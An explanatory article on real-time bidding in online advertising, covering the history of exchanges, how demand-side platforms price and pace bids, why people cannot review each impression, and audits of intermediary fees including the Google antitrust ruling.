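# Real-time bidding and the removal of people from individual advertising decisions

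## What is real-time bidding, and how were ads bought before it?

Real-time bidding (RTB) is a way of selling online advertising space in which software holds a separate auction for each showing of an ad while the web page or app loads. An impression is one showing of an ad to one visitor, and prices are quoted per thousand impressions (CPM, for "cost per mille"). RTB is one form of programmatic advertising, which covers all buying and selling of ads by software. The people who run a campaign decide how much to spend, whom they want to reach and the most they will pay. Their software then buys impressions one at a time, without anyone reviewing each purchase.

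In the 1990s people did nearly all of this work themselves.

### Buying by hand

The first true banner ad on the web ran on 27 October 1994, when the online magazine HotWired carried one for the telephone company AT&T. The date comes from Wang, Zhang and Yuan's 2017 academic overview, *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting*. Somebody wrote the ad directly into the page's code. People also counted its audience by hand. John Nardone, who led the media department at the agency Modem, told the trade publication Digiday that publishers sent him log files listing everything their servers had delivered. His staff searched the files for the name of the ad's image, at first marking it with a highlighter pen.

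As more sites began to carry ads, buying ad space became routine. A buyer, working for the advertiser (the organisation that pays for the ad) or its agency, chose a site and negotiated with the sales staff of the publisher, the owner of the site. They agreed a fixed price for a block of impressions and signed an insertion order, a written agreement with the details of the campaign. Many attached the *Standard Terms and Conditions for Internet Advertising* (2015), which the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the online advertising trade body, drew up with the American agencies' association. Under an earlier version, printed in MediaPost's *IAB and AAAA Agree on Terms, Conditions*, an agency could give 14 days' written notice of cancellation from the 16th day of the campaign.

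Negotiating ad sales directly did not scale. According to a US federal court's antitrust opinion in *United States v. Google LLC*, millions of businesses wanted to advertise online but had no time to negotiate with each publisher. Publishers could not predict how many visits they would get, so they struggled to tell how much ad space they could promise, and much of it went unsold. Google wrote in *The DoubleClick Ad Exchange* (2009) that planning and managing a display campaign often took thousands of hours and that some publishers could not sell up to 80% of their space. The 80% figure is a worst case, and Google was launching a product to fix these problems, but the court heard the same complaint from publishers.

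### Ad servers and ad networks

The first tasks to be automated were putting ads on web pages and counting them. An ad server is software that stores ads, places one on a page when a visitor opens it, and counts the ads it shows. NetGravity, founded in 1995, sold one to publishers, including Yahoo. Richy Glassberg, who sold online ads at Turner Broadcasting in those years, told Digiday that this was a breakthrough because publishers had previously received an insertion order and then hard-coded the ad into the page.

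Ad networks came next. A network signed up publishers with space to fill and advertisers with ads to place, and its software matched them. DoubleClick was one of the first, in 1996, according to the software company Clearcode, which gives the reason for their appearance as unsold space on one side and, on the other, the chore of signing a separate order with every publisher. A buyer now uploaded an ad, set a price and some limits, and left it to the network to find the pages. The network had taken over the choice of site, which had been the heart of the media buyer's job, at least for the cheap leftover space that networks mostly handled. (Established publishers went on selling their best positions through their own staff.)

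Networks also passed spaces they could not fill to other networks, which might pass them on again, and each network took a cut. The companies that built the first ad exchanges offered to replace these handovers with an auction.

### Who built the first exchange

An ad exchange is a marketplace where many buyers and sellers of ad space trade through one auction system. People connected with two different companies have each claimed that their company had the first one.

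Right Media, in New York, opened its ad exchange in 2005. Michael Barrett, who ran the ad-selling company AdMeld, later told AdExchanger that the launch was a turning point. VideoWeek (2018) credits Right Media's Brian O'Kelley with creating the first ad exchange and real-time bidding. The Trade Desk's profile *Jeff Green* instead calls AdECN, in California, "the world's first online advertising exchange"; Green founded both AdECN and The Trade Desk. Bill Urschel, AdECN's chief executive, said he doubts Right Media's claim in *Bill Urschel* (2022), an episode of the advertising history podcast PaleoAdTech. The hosts thought the dispute was about semantics.

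The dates partly settle which exchange came first. Urschel and a partner formed the company that became AdECN in 2003. A profile on a job board, SHRM's *Company Profile*, puts AdECN's founding in October 2004 but its commercial launch in October 2006 in Britain and March 2007 in the United States. A report from the time, ClickZ's *Online Ad Exchanges Sprout Up*, cites a count by Right Media's chief executive of more than 50 ad networks trading on the company's exchange, on behalf of 2,900 advertisers and 7,900 publishers. AdECN's exchange then had one network, in which AdECN held a controlling interest. So AdECN may well have been the older project, but Right Media had the first exchange with many participants.

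The exchanges removed the bargaining between middlemen. On Right Media's exchange, ad networks traded on behalf of advertisers and publishers, and an auction decided which network's ad filled a space and at what price.

ClickZ reported at the time that Right Media auctioned every ad in real time. But in September 2009, in *Google's Ad Exchange Opens for Business*, ClickZ reported that Right Media did not offer real-time bidding, though some smaller marketplaces did. These reports can both be true, because Right Media probably ran an auction for each impression using prices and rules that buyers had set in advance. In real-time bidding, the buyer's computers calculate a bid after receiving details of the impression, such as the visitor's location and whether the advertiser has encountered the browser before.

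### Google and the common language

In 2007 Yahoo bought O'Kelley's company (Fortune, 2012), Microsoft bought AdECN for a rumoured $50–75 million (PaleoAdTech), and Google agreed to buy DoubleClick for $3.1 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission voted 4–1 to close its investigation of the Google deal (*Statement of Federal Trade Commission Concerning Google/DoubleClick*). On 11 March 2008 Google announced that it had completed the purchase and promised advertisers better targeting and measurement (Google, 2008). By then DoubleClick had the leading ad server for publishers, with 60% of that market, and a new ad exchange.

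In September 2009, Google reopened the exchange with new technology and real-time bidding. Google's *Announcing the new DoubleClick Ad Exchange* (2009) described the typical buyers as ad networks and agency-run networks, and the sellers as large publishers. According to O'Kane's *New DoubleClick Ad Exchange Is Open, Neutral And Allows Real-Time Bidding* (2009), agencies and networks could trade by invitation only. Smaller businesses that already bought ads through Google's AdWords service were included automatically, without needing to know the exchange existed.

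Professional buyers, given the option, quickly stopped fixing prices beforehand and let a program price each impression as it came up. Google (2011) reported that real-time bids accounted for 8% of spending on its exchange in January 2010 and 68% in May 2011, though these figures cover only Google's own marketplace.

Exchanges and bidding companies still had to agree, pair by pair, on how their computers would exchange messages. In November 2010, three companies that bid for advertisers and three that sold for publishers began a pilot called OpenRTB, according to *OpenRTB Version 3.0* (2020) from IAB Tech Lab, the industry's technical standards body. The pilot's first goal was a shared format for block lists. A format for bidding messages followed in February 2011 for mobile ads, and a version covering display, mobile and video ads came out that June. OpenRTB became an IAB standard in January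 2012. Engineers still had to connect each pair of companies, but they no longer had to design a new message format each time, and one bidding program could bid for space on many exchanges at once.

### One ad and one dollar

Suppose a shoe company, the advertiser, puts a dollar into a campaign. Planners at its agency set up the campaign in a demand-side platform (DSP), the software that bids on the advertiser's behalf. They enter the budget, the audience, the kinds of site to use or avoid, and the price limits. After that, the agency's staff watch totals and adjust settings.

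A reader opens an article on a newspaper's site. The newspaper is the publisher, and its publisher ad server offers the impression to one or more ad exchanges. Publishers connect to buyers through a supply-side platform (SSP), software that puts their ad space on the market. One firm often runs both the SSP and the exchange. The exchange sends many DSPs a bid request, a message that describes the page, the ad space and the visitor. The shoe company's DSP works out what this reader is worth to the campaign and either sends back a bid or declines. The exchange sends the highest bid to the newspaper's ad server, which compares it with bids from other exchanges, rejects any below the newspaper's minimum price, and shows the winning ad. Tom Kershaw of the exchange company Magnite testified in the Google case that his firm had 250 milliseconds to run its auction.

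In one example from the court opinion on FindLaw, rival exchanges offer $1.07, $1.08 and $1.10 per thousand impressions. At the highest price, the shoe company pays about a tenth of a cent to show its ad to this reader. The money passes back through the firms that operate the software, and each keeps a fee. The court found that such firms typically receive between $20 and $40 of every $100 that advertisers spend on digital advertising.

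The chain can be longer than this, because an exchange may pass the impression on to a second exchange, which bids in the first one's auction as a buyer would. The OpenRTB specification, which IAB Tech Lab maintains, assumes only that each company has a business relationship with its immediate neighbours in that transaction. A company in the middle may not know about the rest. Under the old system, a signed order would have named both the shoe company and the newspaper, but now the two may have no dealings with each other.

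### Open auctions, private marketplaces and closed platforms

The sale to the shoe company was an open auction, in which any buyer whose software was connected to the exchange could bid. Publishers that don't want to sell to everyone can set up a private marketplace, an automated auction open only to invited buyers, on terms agreed beforehand. Software still handles every impression, but a person on each side has chosen whom to trade with. IAB's *OpenRTB* page dates full support for these deals to version 2.2 of the standard, in April 2014.

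Closed platforms, which the trade calls walled gardens, sell ads through their own technology. Meta sells space on Facebook and Instagram, and Google sells space beside its search results, only through tools they own. YouTube, Amazon Prime and Disney also use in-house technology to sell ads in streamed video. These sales can be just as automatic as those on the open web. Wang and colleagues note that Google has priced search ads by auction since February 2002, before any of the exchanges existed. The two kinds of sale differ in who can see them. On the open web, several companies handle each impression, and each may keep a record of it. On a closed platform, the seller also runs the auction and largely measures the results itself.

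Evidence about one kind of ad sale may not apply to another. Measurements of fraud in open auctions are weak evidence about fraud in private marketplaces, where the buyers have picked the sellers, and the results of an experiment on Facebook or a search engine may not hold for banner ads on a news site.

### How large the market is

The court in the Google case found that the bidding process runs many billions of times a day. Its firmest figure is from 2014, when the major ad exchanges accounted for more than one trillion impressions a month, or about 33 billion a day. That figure covers only exchanges, so it leaves out the closed platforms, and it may count an impression twice if the publisher offered it in two places.

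Companies in the market report larger-sounding numbers because they count something other than sales. Kershaw told the court that his firm ran billions of auctions an hour, but an auction may not end in a sale. Wang and colleagues report that one DSP, Fiksu, claimed to process 32 billion impressions a day, which is nearly the whole 2014 total for the exchanges. Fiksu did not buy all of these, and was almost certainly counting the offers its computers received. Since an exchange sends each offer to many DSPs, adding up such claims would count the same reader many times.

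Spending is harder to estimate than volume. O'Kane put the market for non-premium display ads, the leftover space that the exchanges set out to sell, at $5 billion in 2009. When the OpenRTB pilot began a year later, programmatic sales made up 4% of the display market, according to eMarketer figures on IAB's page. In 2013 eMarketer, a research firm, forecast that real-time bidding would reach 29% of digital advertising by 2017. The court noted that worldwide spending on digital advertising had passed spending on television by 2016, but that total includes search and social media as well as everything sold on exchanges. None of these figures measures what advertisers now spend through real-time auctions.

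## How does software decide on a single ad, and why can no person check it?

When a reader opens the newspaper's article, the shoe company's demand-side platform (DSP) has about a tenth of a second to decide whether to bid for the ad space and how much to offer. It does a short calculation that combines the chance that this reader will buy shoes, the value of a sale, the state of the campaign's budget and an estimate of what rivals will pay.

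### What the exchange sends

IAB Tech Lab's *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016) requires only two items in a bid request, an identification number and a description of at least one ad space. Nearly everything that helps a DSP set a price is in optional blocks of data about the site or app, the device and the person using it.

The site data can include the address of the page, its subject, the page the visitor came from and the search phrase that led there. For the device, the exchange can send the IP address, the make and model, the mobile carrier, an advertising identifier and a location in latitude and longitude. The user data can include a year of birth, a gender, a list of interests and an ID that lasts long enough for the DSP to limit how often one person gets the same ad. Data companies can add their own labels for the visitor, such as "auto intenders" and "auto enthusiasts"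 in one of IAB Tech Lab's sample requests. Another sample describes a man born in 1984 using a weather app on an iPhone in Los Angeles, and it gives his postal code and coordinates.

The request also includes the seller's terms, such as the minimum price, the auction type, and the advertisers or product categories the publisher refuses.

The DSP works from this description without opening the page. The description can lack detail. Publishers may hide a site's name behind an alias, and bidders treat any missing field as unknown. When a video player runs on other people's sites, even the exchange may not have the page's address. IAB Tech Lab is still adding detail. Winslow (2026), in *IAB Tech Lab Announces New OpenRTB Attributes*, reported on new fields for live content that were open to public comment until 28 May 2026.

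### The deadline

Each request can include a deadline in a field named tmax. IAB Tech Lab defines it as the longest time, in milliseconds, that the exchange allows for bids to arrive, including internet travel time. The exchange sets the limit, which is 120 milliseconds in IAB Tech Lab's sample request for a video ad. Bidders on Google's exchange get between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the ad format and auction type, according to Google's *Testing and Releasing Your Application*. Google leaves late replies out of the auction.

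Google's guidance is less clear on how many late replies it tolerates. The testing guide allows 2% of requests to miss the deadline, while *Latency Restrictions and Peering* asks for only 85% of replies on time. Under both rules, Google sends fewer requests to a bidder that is often late. Because data takes longer to travel farther, Google advises bidders to put their servers near its trading locations in Northern Virginia, the San Francisco Bay Area, Amsterdam and Singapore. The trade news site PPC Land reports that under the later OpenRTB 3.0, an intermediary that passes on a request should shorten the deadline.

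### Losing bidders also get the data

Every DSP that receives the request gets the visitor's data, even if it does not bid. Geoghegan (2025) points out in *What is Real Time Bidding?* that losing DSPs can keep this data and add it to their existing profiles. Some companies, she writes, take part in auctions only to collect the data. She cites a US Federal Trade Commission finding that some popular exchanges can handle tens of billions of auctions a day, and that each auction may send data to dozens of bidders, though only the winner uses it to show an ad.

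Geoghegan is a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns against real-time bidding. She puts the number of auctions, rather than ads sold, at 178 trillion a year in the United States and Europe, or roughly 490 billion a day. A bid request can carry a do-not-track signal, but Geoghegan objects that nothing technical restricts what a company does with the data after receiving it.

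### From a visitor to a price

The DSP first throws out requests it has no use for. OpenRTB includes a list of codes a bidder can use to explain why it declined. The codes cover cases where the visitor looks like a bot, the IP address belongs to a data centre, the advertiser has blocked the site, the bidder cannot match the user to its own records, or the person has already been shown the day's maximum number of ads. According to PPC Land, an overloaded bidder may also decline requests to keep up.

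For the requests that remain, the DSP estimates the chance that the ad will lead to a click or a sale. Sales are so rare that few combinations of one user, one site and one ad have any history to learn from. *Real Time Bid Optimization with Smooth Budget Delivery in Online Advertising* (Lee, Jalali and Dasdan, 2013) describes how Turn, the DSP where the three worked, dealt with this. Turn's software arranged ads in a hierarchy, from the single image up to the campaign, the advertiser and its industry, with similar hierarchies for sites and users. When an ad had little history, the software relied on results from the levels above it, and a statistical model combined the levels into one probability. A new campaign had no history, so Turn started it on sites that had worked for similar campaigns and bid on a random selection of other requests to learn more.

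Suppose the shoe company values a sale at $40, and the DSP predicts a 0.0002 chance that showing the ad to this reader will produce one. That is one sale for every 5,000 such impressions. The impression is worth

0.0002 × $40 = $0.008,

or $8 per thousand (CPM). Turn's software began in the same way, with the predicted rate of sales multiplied by the amount the advertiser was willing to pay for each one.

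In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the shoe company had unlimited money, its best bid would be exactly $8. Its bid would affect whether it won but not what it paid, so bidding less could lose an impression that was worth more than its price, and bidding more could make the company overpay.

### Making the budget last

Most campaigns cannot afford every impression that is worth its price. A DSP that bid the full $8 each time might use up the day's budget by noon and miss better readers in the evening. To prevent this, the software applies a budget multiplier, here called *m*, that stands for what the money could earn elsewhere in the campaign. If *m* is 0.6, then the last dollar in the budget can buy impressions worth $1.60. This impression is therefore worth buying only if it also returns at least $1.60 for each dollar, and the most the DSP should bid in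 a second-price auction is

*v* / (1 + *m*) = $8 / 1.6 = $5 CPM,

where *v* is the value of the impression. When the budget is large enough to cover everything worth buying, *m* is zero and the bid goes back to $8.

Engineers call spreading out a budget "pacing." The method above is bid modification, in which the DSP lowers or raises its bids. The alternative is throttling, in which the DSP keeps its bids the same but skips some auctions. If two impressions are each worth $8 CPM, but one sells for $3 and the other for $6, a DSP that throttles at random is as likely to skip the $3 impression as the $6 one. A DSP that lowers its bid to $5 loses only the $6 impression.

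Turn combined the two methods. Lee and colleagues divided the day into slots and gave each campaign a pacing rate, the share of suitable requests on which it would bid. After each slot, the software multiplied the rate by the next slot's planned spending and divided it by the last slot's actual spending, with corrections for expected changes in traffic and in the share of auctions won. If a campaign bid on 30% of requests and spent $120 when the next slot's plan was $100, the rate would fall to 25%, other things being equal. The software dropped requests with a low predicted response first. It also raised bids for campaigns that had trouble spending their budgets and lowered them for campaigns that spent easily.

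Turn put this system into use, and Lee and colleagues compared it with the company's earlier methods on real campaigns. Seven campaigns with a fixed bid price ran for a week under each method, and their click rate was on average 123% higher with the new system. In ten campaigns that aimed for a low cost per sale or other action, the reported improvement averaged 31%, although one campaign did slightly worse. That figure is a percentage of the new cost, and the average saving was about 20% of the old cost.

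In the third set of results, Lee and colleagues report a 19% improvement in ten campaigns that aimed for cheap clicks, but their printed table shows a higher cost per click for the new system in all ten. Somebody probably swapped the labels on the two rows, because the percentages fit if the labels are reversed. All three tests were small, and Turn's own staff ran them on Turn's product. The tests counted clicks and recorded sales, neither of which shows that an ad caused anybody to buy.

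Later work has tended to simplify the rule or add more elaborate control methods. *Analysis of a Learning Based Algorithm for Budget Pacing* (Hajiaghayi and Springer, 2022) studies a very simple form of bid modification. After each period, the software divides the remaining budget by the number of periods left, divides the result by what it spent in the last period, and multiplies its bid by that ratio. With $900 left for nine periods and $125 spent in the last one, a $5 bid would drop to $4. Hajiaghayi and Springer wrote that two major companies where they had worked were implementing the method.

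They prove that the rule settles on a steady bid as long as spending rises more slowly than the square of the bid. At that limit, where doubling the bid quadruples spending, each correction overshoots and the bid swings back and forth. Spending can easily rise this fast, because a higher bid may both win more auctions and raise the price of each win. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) covers several steadier alternatives, including controllers of the kind that engineers use to hold a machine at a set speed or temperature.

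### From second-price to first-price auctions

Lee and colleagues assumed that exchanges ran second-price auctions, which were still the default in the 2016 version of OpenRTB. Exchanges have since moved towards first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid.

Competition gave exchanges a reason to switch from second-price to first-price auctions. Chen dates the spread of header bidding to 2015. With this technique, a publisher offers the same impression to several exchanges at once. If the two highest bids on a second-price exchange are $8 and $3, the exchange offers the publisher about $3. A first-price exchange whose highest bid is $4 offers $4 and gets the sale, even though the second-price exchange had a buyer willing to pay $8.

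In a first-price auction, a DSP that bids the full value of an impression gains nothing by winning it. It has to bid less, which the trade calls bid shading, and the difficulty is in choosing how much less. A lower bid leaves more profit on each win but wins less often. If *F*(*b*) is the chance that a bid of *b* wins, the DSP looks for the bid that makes

(*v* − (1 + *m*)*b*) × *F*(*b*)

as large as possible. The first part is the gain from winning, after allowing for what the money could earn elsewhere, and the second is the chance of winning.

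For the shoe company, *v* is $8 and *m* is 0.6. Suppose that the chance of winning rises evenly with the bid, from zero at $0 to certainty at $8, so that *F*(*b*) = *b*/8. These are the results for four possible bids, with all amounts per thousand impressions:

| Bid | Chance of winning | Gain from winning | Average gain per auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 12.5% | $6.40 | $0.80 |
| $2.50 | 31.25% | $4.00 | $1.25 |
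| $4.00 | 50% | $1.60 | $0.80 |
| $5.00 | 62.5% | $0 | $0 |

The best bid is $2.50 per thousand impressions, half of what the shoe company would have bid in a second-price auction. At that price, the 5,000 impressions it needs on average to make one sale worth $40 cost $12.50.

The DSP has to estimate the curve *F* from earlier auctions, and exchanges differ in how much they reveal. An exchange may send losing bidders a notice with the winning price, but OpenRTB also allows it to withhold the price or send no notice. If the estimate is wrong, the DSP either overpays or loses auctions that it should have won.

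### The sale, the ad and the bill

After the deadline, the exchange chooses a winner and sends that DSP a win notice. The DSP may have included the ad's code in its bid, or it may send the code in reply to the notice. The exchange passes the code towards the reader's browser, which loads the ad.

The shoe company can win the auction without owing money. IAB Tech Lab separates the win notice from a billing notice, which the exchange sends when the impression becomes chargeable. Each exchange decides when that happens, and most wait until the browser or app has received or displayed the ad, since a reader may leave the page before it appears.

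The pacing software tracks its spending through the billing notices. If they arrive late, its total is too low and it can go on bidding after the money has run out. A common cause of late notices, according to IAB Tech Lab, is an app fetching a full-screen video ad in advance and storing it. To guard against overspending, Turn ran separate programs that paused a campaign when it exceeded its allowance for the time slot and stopped it when the daily budget was gone.

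### What people set

The people at the agency fill in a form, but they never choose this reader or the $2.50. In Chen's example, an advertiser on LinkedIn enters a budget of $1,000, start and end dates, an audience of machine learning engineers and the goal of getting as many clicks as possible. It may also set a limit of $2 per click. The shoe company's campaign takes much the same inputs, often with a cap on the bid or on the average CPM, though some newer campaign types let the software choose the audience too. Publishers and exchanges may have somebody approve the ad itself, but they only need to do so once per ad.

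The software supplies the other numbers: the 0.0002, the multiplier *m* and the curve *F*. It recalculates them as results come in.

Each entry in the form affects every purchase. If a planner changes the value of a sale from $40 to $50, the DSP raises all its bids by 25% until the pacing software reacts. A typing error there does far more damage than one bad impression, but a person can catch it by reading one page of settings.

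### The cost of looking at every ad

A person approving each purchase would have to read and judge the web page before the exchange's deadline, and nobody can do that in 120 milliseconds. There are also too many requests for people to review. Lee and colleagues reported that Turn processed close to a million requests a second in 2013, and Wang and colleagues cite a later peak of 2.5 million. If each review took five seconds, one million requests a second would keep five million reviewers busy at all times.

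Checking ads after the purchase would remove the deadline and limit the work to ads the campaign had bought, but it would still cost far more than the ads themselves. In its programmatic benchmark for the first quarter of 2026, the Association of National Advertisers, the main trade body for American advertisers, gives a price of $4.42 per thousand impressions, or 0.44 cents each. Five seconds of work by a reviewer who earns $30 an hour costs 4.2 cents, more than nine times as much.

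A $1 million campaign at the same price buys about 226 million impressions. Reviewing each one for five seconds would take about 314,000 hours, or 157 people working full time for a year, and would cost about $9.4 million in wages. To keep wages to a tenth of the advertising budget, each reviewer would have to judge about 19 impressions a second.

More accurate reviewers would not change this result, because checking an impression can save at most its price. Even if all 226 million impressions were worthless and the reviewers caught every one, the advertiser would spend $9.4 million to recover $1 million. At this wage and speed, checking an impression costs more than buying it until the CPM reaches about $42.

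A reviewer also couldn't check the most important number, the reader's chance of buying. Someone looking at the page can see that it is empty, offensive or in the wrong language, but not whether the reader's chance of buying shoes was 0.0002 or 0.0001. If it was 0.0001, the impression was worth $4 CPM and the DSP bid too much. The outcome of a single impression doesn't show which figure was right, because even at 0.0002, 4,999 out of 5,000 impressions lead to no sale. To measure the true rate to within about 10%, an analyst needs around 100 sales, which at that rate takes half a million impressions.

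So people have to judge the software by its totals. They can also make one decision cover many purchases, for example by approving a site before the campaign starts or by checking a small sample of impressions afterwards. If paying a person to examine a site for an hour costs $30 and the campaign then buys a million impressions there, the review adds three cents to the price of each thousand.

Checking an ad placement can be worth the expense when a bad one can cost the advertiser more than the price of the impression. If one impression in 10,000 would cost the advertiser $500 in complaints or lost customers, the average loss is five cents per impression, and a five-second check that reliably caught those cases would pay for itself.

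## How much of the advertiser's money do intermediaries take?

The court in the Google case found that the firms between the shoe company and the newspaper typically keep $20 to $40 of every $100. Two advertisers' trade bodies, one British and one American, have tried to find a more precise figure by tracing real payments along the chain. Their headline figures differ, mainly because they counted different things.

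### The British audit

In January 2018 a committee of ISBA, which represents British advertisers, asked how much of its members' programmatic spending ended up as revenue for publishers. ISBA hired the accounting firm PwC to find out, and its *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020) came out more than two years later. Fifteen large advertisers, including Unilever, Tesco and British Airways, helped pay for the study. Twelve publishers, including the Guardian and the Telegraph, shared their revenue records.

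To trace the money, PwC had to match each impression's record in the DSP's log, which shows the winning bid, with its record in the SSP's log, which shows what the sale brought in on the publisher's side. Between 1 January and 20 March 2020, the 15 advertisers' ads ran 267 million times on the 12 publishers' sites. PwC could match the records for 31 million of these impressions, or 12%.

On those impressions, publishers received 51% of what the advertisers spent. Agencies received 7% and DSPs 8%. Another 10% paid for the advertisers' other tools, mainly ad servers, targeting data and verification (software that checks where ads ran and who saw them). SSPs received 8%, and 1% went to other technology on the publishers' side. PwC couldn't assign the remaining 15% to anybody.

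ISBA called this 15% the "unknown delta." It arises because the winning bid in the DSP's log often doesn't match the gross revenue in the SSP's log. The gap ranged from zero on some supply chains to 86% on one, and was between 2% and 23% on most. PwC suggested several possible causes, including fees that the logs don't show, private trading deals, currency conversion, resale between technology companies and errors in its own estimates. Only some of these are payments to intermediaries, so intermediaries took between 34% and 49% of the money, depending on how much of the delta went to them.

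Sam Tomlinson, who led the study, said in PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* that the real story was how hard the data had been to get and how poor it was, though much of the coverage treated the delta as the main finding. The 15 advertisers reached the 12 publishers through about 290 supply chains. PwC sometimes needed approval from four companies for a single data set covering one part of one chain. The companies wrote dates in at least five formats, and one used "Seller_revenue_CPM" for what another called "trackerRevenue." PwC spent more than a year obtaining records for less than three months of advertising, and ISBA says the project cost many times what the advertisers had put in.

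The sample also covered only well-known publishers and agencies that had agreed to disclose their charges, so the study could not detect the hidden margins that some agencies earn. Only 19% of the advertisers' impressions went to the 12 publishers. The rest were spread across other sites, 40,524 of them for the average advertiser. On these figures, the 31 million traced impressions were about 2% of what the advertisers bought. PwC presumed, plausibly, that the remainder would look worse, but it did not check.

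ISBA and PwC repeated the study in 2023, and the unexplained part of the spending was much smaller. That fits Tomlinson's view that bad records accounted for at least some of the original gap.

### The American audit

The Association of National Advertisers (ANA) published its own study in 2023, using data from 21 marketers who had spent $123 million on 35.5 billion open-web impressions, an average of about $3.46 per thousand. The study's best-known finding is that only 36 cents of every dollar entering a DSP "effectively reaches the consumer."

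Intermediaries kept 29 of the other 64 cents, mostly as DSP and SSP fees. Sellers of the ad space received 71 cents, but 35 of those paid for impressions the ANA considered unproductive. Some of these impressions were invalid traffic, such as visits by bots. Some failed the industry's viewability test, which requires enough of the ad to be on screen for long enough. Others ran on sites built only to carry ads, or in places where the measuring software could not tell whether the ad was viewable.

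The 36 cents is probably too low in one respect, because people may well have seen some of the ads that the software could not measure. It is also too high in that the ANA did not count agency fees or the cost of ads beside unsuitable content. The ANA's claim that marketers could gain $22 billion in efficiency is weaker still, because it extrapolates from 21 companies to the whole market.

The British and American audits are closer than their respective figures of 51% and 71% make them appear. ISBA's breakdown includes agency fees and the advertisers' other tools, which make up 17% of spending. Without them, publishers received 51 of the remaining 83 pence in the pound, or 61%. Leaving out the unknown delta as well raises their share to 75%, and the American figure falls between the two. The comparison is rough because the ANA's fees include some targeting data that ISBA counted under tools.

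### The ANA's quarterly figures

The ANA now publishes a quarterly benchmark with Fiducia, a technology company whose system matches the logs. Its main measure, the TrueAdSpend Index, is the share of spending that pays for impressions that are measurable, viewable, free of fraud and not on sites made for advertising. The index reached 45.1% in the second quarter of 2026, which the ANA (2026) called a record.

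Whether that is a record depends on the comparison. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark Q3 2025* (2025) gives one result that includes connected TV (television watched through internet-connected devices) and one that excludes it. The result without connected TV was already 47.1%. The table lists the two kinds of result separately.

| Period | Ads covered | Fees | Unproductive impressions | TrueAdSpend |
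|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 study | Open web | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| Q3 2025 | Web and mobile | 26.9% | 26.1% | 47.1% |
| Q2 2025 | With connected TV | 25.2% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Q3 2025 | With connected TV | 23.8% | 37.2% | 39.0% |
| Q2 2026 | With connected TV | 27.2% | 27.7% | 45.1% |

(The 27.7% is what remains after subtracting the other two shares from 100%.)

Connected TV lowers the index because the software often couldn't measure those ads. In the third quarter of 2025, 21.5% of spending went to impressions the software couldn't measure with connected TV included, and 12.2% without it. Connected TV also lowers the average fee, because the typical advertiser paid 21.0% in fees on connected TV ads and 27.2% on web and mobile ads.

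The last two rows also describe different groups of advertisers. The ANA had usable data from 21 marketers in the third quarter of 2025 and from 66 by the first quarter of 2026, when the index was 43.3% (ANA, 2026). Part of the rise since 2025 may be due to this change in the group of marketers.

The ANA describes some of its own figures confusingly. The Q3 2025 report says that the median advertiser's TrueAdSpend rose to 68.8%, so that nearly seven of every ten ad dollars reached "working media." But 68.8% is just 100% minus the median loss to unproductive impressions, 31.2%, with no fees subtracted. The report does warn readers not to compare the medians with its main breakdown. In the press release for the same quarter, the ANA (2025) described the 47.1% as the share of spending "reaching publishers," though by its own count sellers of web and mobile ads received 73.2%.

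One quarter earlier, the ANA (2025) had instead led with the TrueCPM Index, which compares the average price of all impressions with the effective price of the good ones once the advertiser has also paid for the bad ones. The average price was $5.48 and the effective price was $8.64, a gap of $3.16, or 36.5% of the effective price. The index had fallen from 37.8%, which means the gap had narrowed, although the ANA described it as widening.

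On a like-for-like basis, fees have changed little. On the web and mobile, they fell from 29% in 2023 to 26.9% in 2025. With connected TV included, they fell and then rose to 27.2%, the highest of the three quarters shown in the table. The improvement in the headline figure comes mostly from better placements, and it varies a lot between careful and careless advertisers. A little over a quarter of the money entering a DSP still goes to fees, and the ANA's breakdown leaves out what advertisers pay agencies and ad servers.

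### Why the fees are hard to see

Each firm in the chain keeps a percentage of the money it handles, so the total taken is larger than any one firm's percentage. Suppose the shoe company's DSP keeps 12% of a dollar and the exchange keeps 20% of the rest. The newspaper receives 70.4 cents (0.88 × 0.80), and the two firms together keep nearly 30% of the dollar. If the exchange had bought the space through a second exchange that also kept 20%, the newspaper would have received 56.3 cents. The shoe company knows it paid a dollar and the newspaper knows what it received, but neither can see the other's figure.

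The firms also quote percentages of different amounts. ISBA reported the same SSP fees as about 14% of publisher revenue and about 8% of advertiser spending. The contracted fees were nearer 12% of publisher revenue, although later corrections to the bills may account for the difference. Some participants seemed not to know that they were paying a 5% charge on Exchange Bidding, a Google service through which other exchanges compete for a publisher's space.

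To add up all the charges on one impression, an advertiser needs log-level data, which records each impression's location, its price and the firms that were paid. Access to this data depends largely on contracts. Each company usually has agreements only with the companies next to it in the chain, so the advertiser may need permission from companies it has never dealt with. All 39 marketers in the ANA's benchmark in the third quarter of 2025 had asked their suppliers for their logs and for permission to use them, but only 21 had received both. By early 2026, 66 of 86 marketers had received both.

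Intermediaries fail to share their logs partly from reluctance and partly from confusion. PwC found some that did not know whose permission they needed. An advertiser without the logs has only totals, such as how many impressions it bought and the average price. A DSP can report both accurately without revealing how much of the price went to the publisher.

Even complete logs would not include the auction's rules. Whoever runs the auction decides who bids first, what each bidder knows about its rivals and how the minimum price works. These rules affect which ad wins and what the publisher earns, but they don't appear on a bill as a fee.

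### United States v. Google

An audit can show who receives the money, but not whether a fee is higher than it needs to be. DSPs and exchanges do real work, and 27% might be a fair price for it. The best evidence that at least one large fee was too high comes from the US government's case against Google.

In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for display ads on the open web. These were publisher ad servers, where Google sells DFP, formerly a DoubleClick product, and ad exchanges, where it sells AdX. She found that Google had tied the two products together. She rejected a third claim, about ad networks for advertisers.

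Google's exchange, AdX, kept 20% of each transaction. In a competitive market, an exchange that charges 20% should lose business to one that charges 15%, because the cheaper exchange can pass more of the same bid to the publisher. Judge Brinkema, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Key Excerpts Judge Rules Google Monopolized Digital Advertising Tech*, noted that other exchanges cut their prices but Google did not. She treated Google's ability to hold the fee at 20% as evidence of monopoly power.

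The auction rules helped Google keep its business at that price. Under First Look, AdX could buy an impression before other exchanges could bid. Last Look let AdX see the best price from rival exchanges before bidding. Later, Google's Unified Pricing Rules stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges, which they had done to steer sales to exchanges they preferred.

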